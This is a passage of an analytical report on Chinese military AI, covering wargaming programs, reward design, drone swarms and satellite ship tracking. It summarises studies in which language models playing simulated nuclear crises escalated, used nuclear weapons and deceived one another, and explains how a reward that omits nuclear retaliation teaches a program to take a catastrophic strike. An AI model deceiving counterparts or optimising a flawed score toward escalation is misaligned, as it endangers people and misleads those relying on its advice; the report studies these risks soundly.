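Prophet 1.0 debuted in September 2017 at a forum at the PLA's National Defense University, where it beat human teams seven games to one. It won again that December, three to one. Xiao Yi beat players from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University six to two in April 2018. China Brief treats these results as proof that the idea could work, and warns that real combat is much more complex. The samples are also small. A program that won half its games in the long run would still win at least six games out of eight about one time in seven.

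The next program, AlphaWar, learned first from examples and then through self-play. The Institute of Automation reported that it passed a Turing test in 2020. Chen writes in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that military strategists who had played many rounds with or against it failed to identify it as a machine. The test did not show how well AlphaWar played. Judges also rated it against the top-ranked human in a test tournament on its use of weapons and terrain, coordination, strategy and speed. It trailed the best players in coordination and weapons use.

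Some accounts attribute AlphaWar to DataExa, a company in Xiamen, but the institute's paper presents it as the institute's own work. DataExa's best-known military product is Tianji, a language model it launched in 2023. China: Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* draws on the company's material, which advertises AI agents that build simulated battles for wargames. DataExa also claims that a joint operations command centre used Tianji to speed up threat assessment, target assignment and damage assessment, cutting the whole sequence to eight seconds. If true, this figure probably refers to computing time, since damage can't be assessed until a missile has landed. The security company Recorded Future (2025) advises scepticism about such claims because sellers of military AI have a reason to exaggerate.

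Less is public about War Skull. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* relays an account from Taiwan's defence research institute of a PLA system that combines ready-made blocks of strategy to suit different opponents. Its value in real combat is uncertain. In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, an article in a Taiwanese navy journal, 張 warns that War Skull and Prophet can fill in the missing parts of a battlefield picture and so expose forces that Taiwan is trying to hide. 張 recommends feeding them false data and decoys. But finding hidden pieces on a game map is much easier than finding a ship on a real coast, because the game's designer has already listed every piece and hiding place.

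The Joint Operations College of the National Defense University in Shijiazhuang built an "AI commander" to play the senior commander in large simulations, which had produced poor results because nobody filled that role. According to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World's 1st Virtual Military Commander*, users can give it different temperaments, such as the boldness of Peng Dehuai, who led Chinese forces in the Korean War, or the caution of Lin Biao, another Communist general. Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that it is confined to the laboratory and that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces.

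### Language models join the game

In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the PLA's Information Engineering University had connected a military AI to two commercial chatbots, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. Sun Yifeng and colleagues had described the work in the Chinese journal Command Control & Simulation. Their program turned battlefield data into text, passed it to the chatbots and prompted them to predict the enemy's actions. In one trial, based on the American intervention in Libya in 2011, Ernie Bot predicted the next American move after several rounds of questions. But the war was more than a decade old and widely written about, so the chatbot may have repeated accounts from its training data. Baidu said that it had no partnership with the university and that the researchers could have used the version open to the public.

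The strongest published result comes from *Decision Technology Based on Large Language Model for Wargame* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The team, largely from the Institute of Automation, had a language model plan in two stages, first giving broad tasks to groups of units and then breaking these down into orders for single units. The groups could ask each other for help. After each game the model wrote down what had gone wrong and used these notes in the next one, which let it improve without expensive retraining. In one defeat, red's vehicles drove ahead of their infantry into an ambush. After several more games, they stayed behind the infantry and suffered fewer losses.

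The program won 81 per cent of its games against three opponents, one of which was AlphaWar. It won less often as red (71 per cent) than as blue (91 per cent), which fits the usual imbalance between the sides. Without the weakest opponent, a demonstration program, its average was about 75 per cent. On three further maps, where a program that had merely memorised the first would usually do badly, it won between 76 and 80 per cent of its games, while AlphaWar won between 55 and 61 per cent. No humans took part, so the results only show how the program compares with other programs.

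DeepSeek's models are used differently, to produce the situations that players face. According to DefenseMirror's *Chinese Researchers Deploy DeepSeek AI to Simulate Military Scenarios* (2025), a team under Fu Yanfang at Xi'an Technological University generated 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that the team said would take human commanders up to 48 hours. The comparison is doubtful, because 48 hours would give a human only about 17 seconds for each scenario, which is not enough to plan anything. The computer took about five thousandths of a second for each, too little time for a language model to write them out one after another. It more likely varied the weather, positions and force sizes in a template, or worked on many scenarios at once. This variety is still useful, because a plan that works in one version of a battle may fail in others.

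The U.S. military's publicly known use of AI in wargames is further along than the PLA's. The U.S. Air Force first used WarMatrix, its system for wargames in which people and machines work together, in a two-week event that ended on 27 March 2026 and involved more than 150 participants. No Chinese system in the table has an equally clear record of official use.

### Do any of these games include nuclear weapons?

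No public account of these Chinese systems shows one modelling the use of nuclear weapons. The 2025 standard includes no nuclear action in its examples, but it lets designers define other actions for other levels of war, so its software would not prevent them from adding a nuclear one. The published land games are mostly about squads, vehicles and control of ground.

Other evidence points the same way but is weaker. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that AI for nuclear decisions does not appear in any of the more than 9,000 PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues collected. Those requests exclude secret purchases, which would include any nuclear wargame. Saalman's survey for SIPRI, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), lists "simulation and modelling" among the Chinese uses of AI that bear on nuclear forces,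 but connects it with satellites.

Two links to the nuclear forces are suggestive. DataExa lists the Rocket Force as a customer, but there is no public sign of what the Rocket Force bought. The China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which made Xiao Yi, also develops ballistic missiles. Both organisations do plenty of conventional work, so neither link is evidence of a nuclear game. The PLA almost certainly studies nuclear war in secret exercises, as any nuclear-armed military would, but it is not known whether those exercises use AI.

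### What happens when the score leaves something out

A conventional wargame can still produce bad advice about nuclear risk. Yin and colleagues point out that a wargame has no ready-made reward for reinforcement learning, so the people training a program have to write one. If they count only ground, survivors and kills, the program will learn to maximize those without regard to nuclear risk.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A program has the option of striking a base for dual-capable missiles. Destroying the base scores +10. There is also a 2 per cent chance that the owner thinks its nuclear force is under attack and retaliates with nuclear weapons, which would cost 1,000. The true value of the strike is

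10 − (0.02 × 1,000) = 10 − 20 = −10

The strike is therefore a mistake. But if the designers left nuclear retaliation out of the rules, the program receives only the +10 and learns to hit the base whenever it can. Further training reinforces the mistake because retaliation never occurs in the game.

Adding the missing term helps only if the designers can estimate it. With these numbers, the strike breaks even when the chance of retaliation is 1 per cent. Its value is +5 at 0.5 per cent and −40 at 5 per cent. There is no history of similar attacks to show which figure is closer to the real one. Simulating a million games would not help either, because the simulation uses whatever chance someone entered.

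The discount on later rewards may also make the program undervalue a disaster that comes late. A common setting multiplies each reward by 0.99 for every step of delay. If retaliation comes 100 steps after the strike, its expected penalty shrinks from 20 to about 7, and the program values the strike at about +3. Ending the game before the retaliation arrives has the same effect as leaving retaliation out of the game.

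In a Chinese game, blue might be an American commander deciding whether to attack a DF-26 missile base. If blue's score left out the danger of escalation, Chinese officers would learn to expect an attack that real American commanders might reject as too dangerous. They could respond by planning to fire or disperse their missiles sooner. No public evidence shows that the PLA has made this error, but the scores in the published games contain no term that would prevent it.

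### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Language models can play a wargame without a hand-written reward. Several groups outside China have tested how these models behave in a crisis, but the experiments did not test PLA systems.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), the best-known early study, tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a raw version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to behave as a helpful assistant. In each simulation, one model played eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. The simulations began with a neutral scenario, an invasion or a cyberattack, and the researchers ran each opening ten times per model. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and even from the neutral opening. Nuclear attacks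 were rare, and the raw version of GPT-4 was the most erratic. These models are now several generations old.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with language models simulating the same teams in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected them.

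*AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study from February 2026, drew the most attention. It set three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear states. The models played 21 games. Nine were open-ended and could last 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, which the models were told about. The scenarios included a dispute over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival. One state always began as the aggressor, and some games opened with one side at a slight disadvantage.

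According to AI Frontiers, the models resorted to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, which would be 20 of the 21 games if counted by game. The figure includes limited nuclear use, and all-out attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare. The models also tried to deceive each other about their intentions. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw.

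There are good reasons not to treat the 95 per cent figure as a forecast. All the scenarios were severe crises, and a player told that the game will end on turn 12 has less reason to avoid actions with later consequences. Models played every side, so there is no human rate for comparison. Twenty-one games are also too few to rank the models reliably, especially as they faced different mixtures of scenarios. Gemini played ten of its 14 games against a deadline, while Claude played only six. The models were given only a written scenario, with no population to protect and nobody to hold them responsible.

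AI Frontiers objects more broadly that such experiments study a decision no leader would hand over. A machine could start a nuclear war in this way only if a leader had given it authority in advance or followed its advice against their own judgement, and politicians who guard even minor powers are unlikely to do either. This argument is persuasive about the final order but less reassuring about the days before, when staff might ask a model to predict the enemy's response or draft a list of options. A model that never treats backing down as an option could leave it off the list without anyone noticing.

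The experiments are therefore most useful as a warning about the advice that models give. It is unclear how far this warning applies to China, because all the models in the 2024 and King's College studies were American. A Chinese model with different training, instructions and military data might be more or less cautious. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, published in August 2026, extends this kind of testing to decisions about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Running such a test on DeepSeek's public models would be easy, but the results would be weak evidence of how a version adapted by the PLA would behave.

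### Overconfidence

Simulated victories may mislead commanders more than any single piece of bad advice, because a win rate looks like the probability of winning a real battle. The Institute of Automation's program wins 81 per cent of its games, but that figure measures only its performance against three other programs under one set of rules. Win rates from a secret PLA model of a war over Taiwan, however detailed the model, would also fail to show the real odds if its designers had guessed wrongly about American submarines or the willingness of Taiwanese troops to fight.

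China Brief raised the concern in 2019 that the PLA might overestimate how far lessons from its wargames apply to war. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), by a Japanese officer, returned to the subject. AI Frontiers compares the present with the years before 1914, when European leaders wrongly believed that railways and quick-firing guns favoured the attacker. These technologies favoured the defender, and the result was four years of stalemate. Many people now believe that AI will reward whoever strikes first. If programmers build that belief into a wargame, its results will appear to confirm it.

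The PLA's own habits could make the problem worse. Its units have inflated their evaluations, so officers have an incentive to choose assumptions that let red win. An enemy can also try to mislead the software, a risk the PLA knows from its own training. According to AI Frontiers, the PLA has used recent wargames to practise ways to "break intelligence", with each side's AI trying to distort what the other perceives.

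Wargames can also correct overconfidence, because a program playing blue won't let a general win, as an officer might out of politeness or concern for his career. Chinese researchers have also published defeats. *The Humble Brag*, from the British defence institute RUSI, discusses a Chinese simulation, reported in January 2025, in which American missiles sank one of the PLA Navy's large destroyers. The simulation also hinted at advanced Chinese electronic warfare, and RUSI asks whether publishing this seemingly frank admission was itself a message.

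Published games are therefore a poor guide to what Chinese commanders believe. Ruzic (2026) argues in *The wargaming signalling paradox* that a government that publishes results or plans signals confidence and can then find it harder to change course. The paper's two cases, a Russian general's 2013 article and China's latest five-year plan, are not wargames, so they support the argument only loosely.

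The software offers a partial safeguard. The 2025 standard requires a system to save every order and result in enough detail to replay each game exactly. Officers can use the record to find the assumption on which a victory depended, change it and run the game again. If making a missile slightly less accurate cuts wins from 80 in 100 to 40, the plan depends on that missile, and the officers know to test its accuracy before relying on the plan.

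## What has the PLA built in autonomous drones and swarms?

Drones are the most visible part of Chinese military AI. The PLA and its suppliers have flown, paraded or filmed many kinds, but the evidence for the airframes and launchers is much stronger than the evidence for what the drones can do without human help.

### From remote control to a swarm

A remotely controlled drone takes commands from a distant operator, usually over a radio link, and is nearly useless if the link fails. A drone in automatic flight follows a route programmed before take-off. China Military Online's *3,000 drones light up night sky to mark 77th anniversary* (2026) reports that 3,000 illuminated drones flew over Changchun on 9 November 2026 to mark the PLA Air Force's anniversary. Drones in light shows normally follow paths set in advance, so the number of drones in a show doesn't indicate how autonomous they are.

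With autonomous target recognition, a drone's own computer picks out a vehicle or ship in the camera image and steers towards it, so the drone can finish an attack after losing contact with its operator. This technology is already small enough for cheap aircraft. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) describes a module with target recognition that Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a minor Chinese company, advertises for small quadcopters.

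In a true swarm, the drones share what their sensors detect and divide tasks among themselves, without a central computer or operator assigning them. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) quotes the director of the Chinese Society of Aeronautics and Astronautics, who contrasts swarm algorithms with the "fixed script programs" of single drones. It also cites a Chinese naval engineering article conceding that, before 2021, Chinese researchers had worked mainly on flying large formations while the Americans had moved on to combat missions.

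### How a swarm divides its work

One common way to divide tasks among drones resembles an auction. Each drone calculates how much of a resource, such as flying time, a task would take and sends the figure to its neighbours. The drones compare figures and choose the division that uses the least overall. Suppose drone A can reach a radar in four minutes and a truck in five, while drone B needs six minutes for the radar and 12 for the truck. If A takes the nearer target, B reaches the truck after 12 minutes. If they exchange figures, A takes the truck, B takes the radar, and both arrive within six. When a drone crashes or a new target appears, the drones still flying repeat the calculation.

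A command vehicle with good radio links could do the same calculations for all the drones at once, and footage of the attack would look the same unless the links failed.

If jamming cuts a swarm's link to its operator, the drones can carry on with their last orders, but nobody can call them off. If it cuts the links between the drones, the swarm splits into groups that can't share data. Two groups may then attack the same truck while neither attacks a radar, so designers usually load a fallback plan before launch. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, which makes position errors grow, and two drones may then report one truck as two.

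Chinese claims about jamming rarely specify which of these failures is involved. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a leading swarm developer, says one person can control 96 of its drones. According to Hosford, its engineers told state television in 2026 that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal". 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm* describes another broadcast, which showed one soldier controlling 200 drones that could cooperate after losing contact with the operator. Losing the operator is easier to handle than losing all signal, because drones with no signal cannot exchange bids and can only follow the fallback plan or react to what their own sensors detect. Hosford thinks similar claims from China's civilian sector make CETC's more credible, but those civilian claims are also mostly developers' accounts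 of their own products.

A swarm can also overwhelm defences by numbers. Ditter cites a Chinese article from 2022 that drew on simulations by the US Naval Postgraduate School. In these, eight drones attacked a destroyer equipped with Aegis, the US Navy's main air defence system, and an average of 2.8 got through, so the ship stopped about five. If it could never stop more than five, 15 drones in a raid of 20 would get through. Real defences have no such sharp limit, but the PLA has noticed the advantage of numbers. McCauley, in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, analyses a PLA Daily article of March 2026 on "winning by quantity" in swarm operations.

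### What the PLA and its suppliers have shown

The table uses the same evidence levels as before. Even a successful test-range demonstration counts as a display, because it does not show that a regular unit has the system.

| System | What it is | Highest evidence level | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GJ-11 | Stealthy jet combat drone | In service, by the PLA's own announcement in 2025 | How much it can do without an operator |
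| Jiutian | Large drone built to carry smaller ones | Displayed; first flight in December 2025 | Releasing and controlling a swarm |
| Truck-launched swarms, including Atlas | Small fixed-wing drones fired from a vehicle | Displayed; test-range strike in March 2026 | Performance against jamming and air defences |
| JARI | Multi-purpose unmanned surface vessel | Displayed in 2018 | Regular use by the PLA Navy |
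| Large unmanned submarines | Long vehicles for work far from port | Displayed in the September 2025 parade | Endurance, navigation and weapons |
| CS-200 and CS-500 | Fast, cheap attack drones | Displayed in December 2026 | Planned output and swarming |

The GJ-11 is the furthest along in development. Saalman lists it as a test model, citing a 2024 report, but TWZ's *China’s High-Flying Swarm Mothership Drone Has Flown* (2025) reports that the PLA announced its entry into operational service in November 2025. Its entry into service does not show how autonomous it is, and Saalman writes only that AI "can enhance" its stealth, awareness and independent operation.

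Jiutian has had more publicity, but there is less evidence of what it can do. Its manufacturer, the state-owned aircraft company AVIC, says it has a maximum take-off weight of 16 tonnes, a payload of six tonnes and an endurance of 12 hours. In May 2025 state television broadcast a concept video in which several Jiutians released hundreds of drones that overwhelmed American aircraft carriers, according to The Aviationist (2025). The aircraft first flew seven months later. That short flight tested its overall design and basic flight performance, according to China Daily's *Large, unmanned jet makes maiden flight* (2025). TWZ had only a computer rendering to illustrate the launch of a swarm. Saalman also repeats press claims of hydrogen propulsion and quantum-encrypted communications, but nothing in these accounts of the flight supports them.

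Truck-launched swarms have a longer record of tests. In 2020 CETC tested a vehicle that could launch 48 fixed-wing drones, and released drones from a helicopter. Janes, the defence publisher, described footage of a small swarm simulating an attack on a mock target while its cameras sent pictures to an operator. A Chinese magazine predicted that the vehicle would soon enter PLA service. In May 2021 state television reported a test of a launcher for up to 200 drones. An air force professor called it an important step towards a "true swarm", which implies that the PLA did not yet have one.

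The newest version, Atlas, combines a launch vehicle called Swarm-2 with a command vehicle and a support vehicle. On 25 March 2026 state television showed a complete demonstration on a test range. The system scouted several similar-looking targets, identified the command vehicle among them, launched its drones and hit it, according to Army Recognition's *China's new Atlas drone swarm system demonstrates how algorithm-driven warfare becomes operational*. This is better evidence than a parade because it shows the system identifying a target and then striking it. But the organisers of a range test can choose the targets, the weather and whether anyone jams the links, and television editors choose which attempt to broadcast. The clip listed as CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026) lasts 79 seconds.

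There is less evidence for systems at sea. A state shipbuilder designed JARI for the PLA Navy and for export, but Saalman's account of it rests on a 2018 trade-show report. The large unmanned submarines appeared in the September 2025 parade, which Narang (2025) calls the largest the PLA has held. Honrada (2026) reports in *China pairs undersea drone mothership with multidomain war vision* that China is building what may be the first mothership designed for the very largest types. This is stronger evidence than the parade that China intends to use them, because a country seldom builds a special ship for vehicles it does not expect to use. Hively (2026) reported in November, in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm*, that a Chinese team had set a record with a swarm of 116 underwater drones. Coordination is harder under water, where radio barely travels, but a record for numbers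 does not show whether the drones could search for anything or divide tasks.

Purchase records show the PLA buying parts of a swarm as well as whole drones. The 2020 contracts that Saalman lists include self-organising communications, software to manage a group and sensors to avoid collisions. The later notice for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once shows that the interest continued. Spending forecasts are less reliable. Ditter quotes a forecast, from a financial report on one Chinese drone maker, that the military market would grow from about 6 billion yuan ($840 million) in 2023 to more than 10 billion yuan by the end of 2025. These figures are estimates based on the assumption that China spends about the same share of its defence budget on drones as the United States does.

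At the Zhuhai air show in December 2026, AVIC executives said they would use car-making methods to build the CS-200, which carries 50 kilograms, and the CS-500, which carries 100 kilograms. The Global Times said the production lines could make 10,000 a year and at most 100,000. According to *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026), some systems on display were still prototypes, and others would need close integration with sensors and command networks. A foreign defence executive said that at some point rivals "have to assume it's real, and dangerous". That is a sensible assumption for a military planner, but it means a display can change a rival's plans before the weapon works.

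PLA units use ordinary drones. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) shows army drones scouting and striking an unmanned boat. Neither the film nor its caption suggests a swarm.

The most useful assessment of Chinese swarms comes from a manufacturer, CETC. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) summarises an article by its research institute. CETC says that swarms of identical drones are mature, and that large groups of fixed-wing aircraft can change formation, plan routes and reassign tasks in flight, and recover from losses, jamming and broken communications. It says that mixed swarms operating across air, land and sea are not ready. Drones still have trouble with small targets against a cluttered background, and developers are still exploring how to make them adapt their tactics to an enemy. CETC also criticises duplicated projects and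 hype, and warns against being impressed by "hundreds of drones flying together". It has little reason to invent faults in its own field, although a list of unsolved problems also helps to justify more research money. Its claims of success deserve more caution, particularly on jamming, which it still names as a research priority.

### Could swarms destroy China's nuclear forces?

Chinese writers also worry about swarm attacks on China. On 20 July 2021 an opinion article in the PLA Daily, the PLA's official newspaper, argued that enemy swarms could get through layered air defences and strike before China could retaliate. Richter, who summarises the argument for Jamestown, an American research foundation, lists the possible targets as launchers, command and communications facilities, and early warning systems. An attacker could prevent retaliation without destroying all of them, either by destroying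 the missiles or by stopping the order to fire from reaching them.

The PLA Daily article called the result "unilaterally assured destruction". The phrase reverses mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first. The article warned that with swarms, only the attacker would keep that ability.

Other Chinese experts had already rejected the idea. A 2020 article in the Chinese Journal of International Studies argued that drones with conventional explosives could not destroy reinforced silos and had less range than ballistic missiles. It added that mountain caves would protect mobile launchers and the open ocean would protect submarines.

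A rough calculation, with partly invented numbers, supports those who doubt that drones could disable missile silos. If ten drones must reach each of China's roughly 320 silos to have any chance of disabling it, and defenders shoot down half of those launched, the attacker must launch 6,400. If each drone weighs 300 kilograms, an aircraft with Jiutian's six-tonne payload can carry 20, so the attack needs 320 such aircraft. At Jiutian's top speed of about 700 kilometres an hour, they would take nearly three hours to fly the roughly 2,000 kilometres from the coast to the western silo fields, which would give China time to notice them. Even if the drones reached the silos, a hundred-kilogram charge would probably fail against a door built to withstand a nuclear blast.

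The objections are weaker for other targets. A radar cannot work inside a tunnel, its position is usually known, and a small explosion can disable it. Communications antennas, parked bombers and launchers that have left their tunnels are also fragile. Drones don't always have to fly the whole distance, either. In June 2025 Ukraine damaged strategic bombers deep inside Russia with small drones smuggled close to the airfields in trucks. It would be very hard to put thousands of drones beside China's silos this way, but the method could threaten a few radars or the bomber base at Neixiang.

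Swarms alone are therefore very unlikely to disarm China. They could help a larger attack by blinding radars or exhausting air defences before missiles arrive, and they would be more dangerous if satellites could send them the positions of mobile launchers. Even a raid that destroyed no Chinese missiles could lead to nuclear use if Chinese leaders believed it was the start of a disarming attack.

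The PLA Daily article is evidence of a fear, but it does not show that the United States has such a swarm or plans to use one this way. Such warnings can also be used to argue for Chinese swarms. Ditter notes that in the same year, an article in the journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology cited the "realistic threat" from American drones as a reason to speed up research.

### What are China's own drones for?

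No public evidence shows that China has assigned drones or swarms to attack another country's nuclear forces. The closest example is an article in a Chinese military magazine that proposed using drones against mobile missile launchers, heavy weapons and enemy leaders in a war over Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post's *Drones could play key role in PLA's 'final unification war' on Taiwan*. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so its launchers carry only conventional missiles. Software that recognised them might be adapted to recognise mobile nuclear launchers, but this would matter more against India or Russia than against the United States, which keeps its land-based nuclear missiles in silos.

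Ditter's survey of Chinese writings from 2019 to 2024 also finds a focus on Taiwan. The Chinese writers discuss swarms mainly for an amphibious assault or a blockade, with tasks including scouting beaches, jamming, deception and guiding long-range fire. Saalman includes several drones in a survey of nuclear-related systems because they could watch, disrupt or attack nuclear forces, depending on their payload and mission. Their inclusion does not show that anyone has ordered such missions.

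There is slightly more evidence on defence, though none of it is specific to nuclear sites. Chinese researchers divide defence against swarms into detection, "soft kill" such as jamming, physical destruction and camouflage. They follow foreign work on lasers and high-power microwaves, which could disable many drones without using a missile on each. CNA's *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025) links the recent push in Chinese drone work to the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the attacks on shipping in the Red Sea. Ditter finds that the main worry is protecting the fleet during an invasion of Taiwan. The same equipment could protect a silo field or a warning radar. The PLA notice for more than 250 drones shows interest in using them to guard "military sites", but that term could mean anything from a barracks to a missile base.

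## How does AI help the PLA watch from space and at sea?

To hit a ship with a missile from thousands of kilometres away, the PLA needs to know where the ship is. It wants to get that position from satellites, aircraft, radars and underwater sensors, using AI to search far more data than analysts could examine by hand. Most of the public evidence is about recognising objects in images, with much less on whether the PLA could get an accurate, up-to-date position to a weapon in wartime.

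### From an image to a target

Optical satellites can photograph an American aircraft carrier crossing the western Pacific only in daylight and under a clear sky. Radar satellites send out radio pulses and build an image from the echoes, which works at night and through cloud, but the images are harder to interpret. Other satellites and ground stations pick up the ship's own radar and radio signals. This covers wide areas cheaply, but the crew can switch the transmitters off. According to McCabe (2021), the PLA reportedly depends heavily on such signals to track American ships. In December 2013 the cruiser USS Cowpens, with its transmitters off, came within 12 miles of the Chinese carrier Liaoning before anyone spotted it, and that sighting was by eye. China has launched many more imaging satellites since then.

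A trained program then searches the image. At a resolution of one metre, an aircraft carrier is more than 300 pixels long and a car only four or five. To reduce AI's mistakes with satellite images, the Chinese Academy of Sciences has built a training database with details of more than a million locations, Chen reported.

Even a good program raises many false alarms, because warships are rare. Suppose a day's images contain 10,000 ships, of which 20 are warships, and the program finds 95 per cent of the warships but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other ships. It finds 19 warships and mistakes about 100 merchant ships for warships, so about five out of six alerts are wrong.

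Other data can remove most of these errors. Most merchant ships broadcast their identity, position and course over the Automatic Identification System, a safety network. If software matches 95 of the 100 false alarms to a broadcast, only five false alarms and the 19 warships remain. Probasco and colleagues found many PLA requests for programs that learn normal traffic patterns from these broadcasts and could then pick out unusual ships. But a warship can broadcast a merchant ship's identity, and some merchant crews switch their equipment off.

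Combining sensors also improves the position. If two sensors have typical errors of a and b, and the errors are independent, the best combined estimate has a typical error of

1 / √(1/a² + 1/b²)

If two sensors locate a ship with errors of three and four kilometres, combining their readings reduces the error to 2.4 kilometres. This holds only if both sensors detected the same ship. If the software has matched two different ships, it produces a precise position where there is no ship.

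The software tracks the carrier by predicting its next position from its speed and course, and corrects the prediction whenever a new detection arrives. Between detections, the area the carrier could be in grows with the square of the elapsed time. A carrier that can move at 30 knots in any direction could be anywhere within about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour, and within four times that area after an hour. A ballistic missile fired from 3,000 kilometres away takes roughly a quarter of an hour to arrive, during which the carrier can move 14 kilometres. Trevithick points out that some long-range attacks on moving targets would be difficult or impossible without updates after launch.

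### Why process images in orbit?

Much of the delay comes from sending images to the ground. Suppose a satellite takes 100 scenes, each 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, and stores two bytes per pixel:

100 × 10,000 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes

At 100 megabits a second, the satellite needs about 27 minutes to send the images. A satellite 500 kilometres up stays within reach of a ground station for only about ten minutes at a time, so it would need three passes or a relay. If a program on board finds the ships first, the satellite can send a list of 1,000 ships, at 100 bytes each, in less than a hundredth of a second.

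Many satellites have faster links than this, but they also collect more data. eHangzhou's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026) quotes an estimate that one imaging satellite can produce 0.1 petabytes a day, which would take three months to send at 100 megabits a second. The director of Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, says that nearly 90 per cent of satellite data never reaches the ground, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). He runs a project to put more computers in orbit, so he has a reason to overstate the problem, but the arithmetic supports his claim. Yao, Zhou and colleagues make the same case for very small satellites in *On-Board Intelligent Processing for Remote Sensing Images Based on 20kg Micro-Nano Satellite*.

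Processing images in orbit also means that analysts on the ground cannot check the ones the satellite has thrown away. A sensible compromise is to send a small picture of each detection so that a person can reject false alarms. Sending a square of 500 by 500 pixels takes only a twenty-fifth of a second. However, analysts still receive no picture of a ship that the program misses.

Zhejiang Lab's project is the Three-Body Computing Constellation, whose first 12 satellites reached orbit in May 2025. After nearly nine months of tests, they were running ten AI models, one of them with 8 billion parameters, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). *China launched AI data processing directly in orbit* puts each satellite's speed at 744 trillion operations a second and the whole group's at 5,000 trillion. Twelve satellites at that speed would total almost 9,000 trillion, so some are probably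 slower. Laser links between the satellites carry 100 gigabits a second, a thousand times the rate in the example above.

*AI Constellation Successfully Tasks Robots on Earth From Orbit* (China in Space, 2026) reports plans to add two more groups to the constellation in 2026, and plans for 2,800 satellites around 2035. *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* (Hu and Song, 2026) reports that another Chinese launch, on 24 July 2026, carried three satellites to test technology for AI computing in orbit.

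Zhejiang Lab names only civilian uses for the constellation: deep-space exploration, city management and surveys of natural resources, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The hardware would suit military work just as well, since a program that counts ships in a commercial port can count them in a naval one. Saalman notes that PLA units and state space companies were already ordering image analysis and data fusion systems for satellites in 2020. Computers in orbit have been demonstrated publicly, but the PLA's use of this constellation is unproven.

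### What the published cases measured

Accounts of Chinese satellite AI keep returning to three cases, and each shows less than its headline suggests.

In a 2022 paper, Lin Cunbao and colleagues at the PLA's Space Engineering University reported a 95 per cent success rate in tracking small objects in video from Jilin-1, a family of commercial satellites. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI turns commercial satellite into a spy tracker*, each frame covered more than ten square kilometres at a resolution of about one metre, so a car was only a few pixels and the program could confuse it with other cars. Earlier programs lost a target when it disappeared, for example into a tunnel. The new one estimated where the target was heading and picked it up again when it came out. Older methods succeeded only 14 per cent of the time, according to Asia Times, which explains the claim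 of a nearly sevenfold improvement.

In tests of this kind, precision usually means the share of frames in which the program's estimate falls within a few pixels of the target's true position. The tester normally marks the target in the first frame. If Lin's team did this, the figure measures how well the program follows an object that somebody has already found. It does not count false detections across a wide area. *Object Tracking in Satellite Videos Based on Correlation Filter with Multi-Feature Fusion* (Liu, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a related paper that Lin co-wrote, added a correction for the object's expected path to a standard method that starts from a marked object. Cloud would hide the target, and the prediction would be wrong if the driver turned round inside the tunnel. The researchers said the program "could be uploaded" to satellites, which is not evidence that it has been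 used in orbit.

A harder test gives a lower score. *Multi-object tracking by detecting small objects in satellite video* (2024) reports 63.1 per cent on a measure that requires the program to find many objects as well as follow them. The measure is

1 − (misses + false alarms + swapped identities) / true objects

summed over all frames. If a video contains 100 true object positions and the program misses 20, invents 14 and swaps three identities, it scores 63 per cent. The two papers used different programs and videos, so the lower score does not refute the higher one. It does show how much a result depends on the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Object Tracking Based on Satellite Videos*, a review of the field, attribute the difficulty to coarse images and low frame rates.

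The second case comes from *Chinese smart satellite tracks US aircraft carrier in real time, researchers say*, in which Chen reports that on 17 June 2021 a satellite detected the American carrier USS Harry S. Truman off Long Island, New York, without human help and sent its coordinates to Beijing. (Saalman's survey gives the date as May 2022, when the newspaper reported it.) The claim comes from Yang Fang and colleagues at DFH Satellite, a state-owned manufacturer. They said the satellite could analyse more than 200 high-definition frames a second, which measures its speed but not its accuracy.

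If the account is true, it is better evidence than the Jilin-1 figure because the program worked in orbit on a real warship. But it is a single success, and nobody can calculate how reliable the satellite was without knowing how many ships it missed or misidentified. The Truman was also close to home in peacetime. A satellite in low orbit passes over a ship in minutes, so following a ship for hours takes many satellites. Task & Purpose could not verify the claim, and the Pentagon did not comment.

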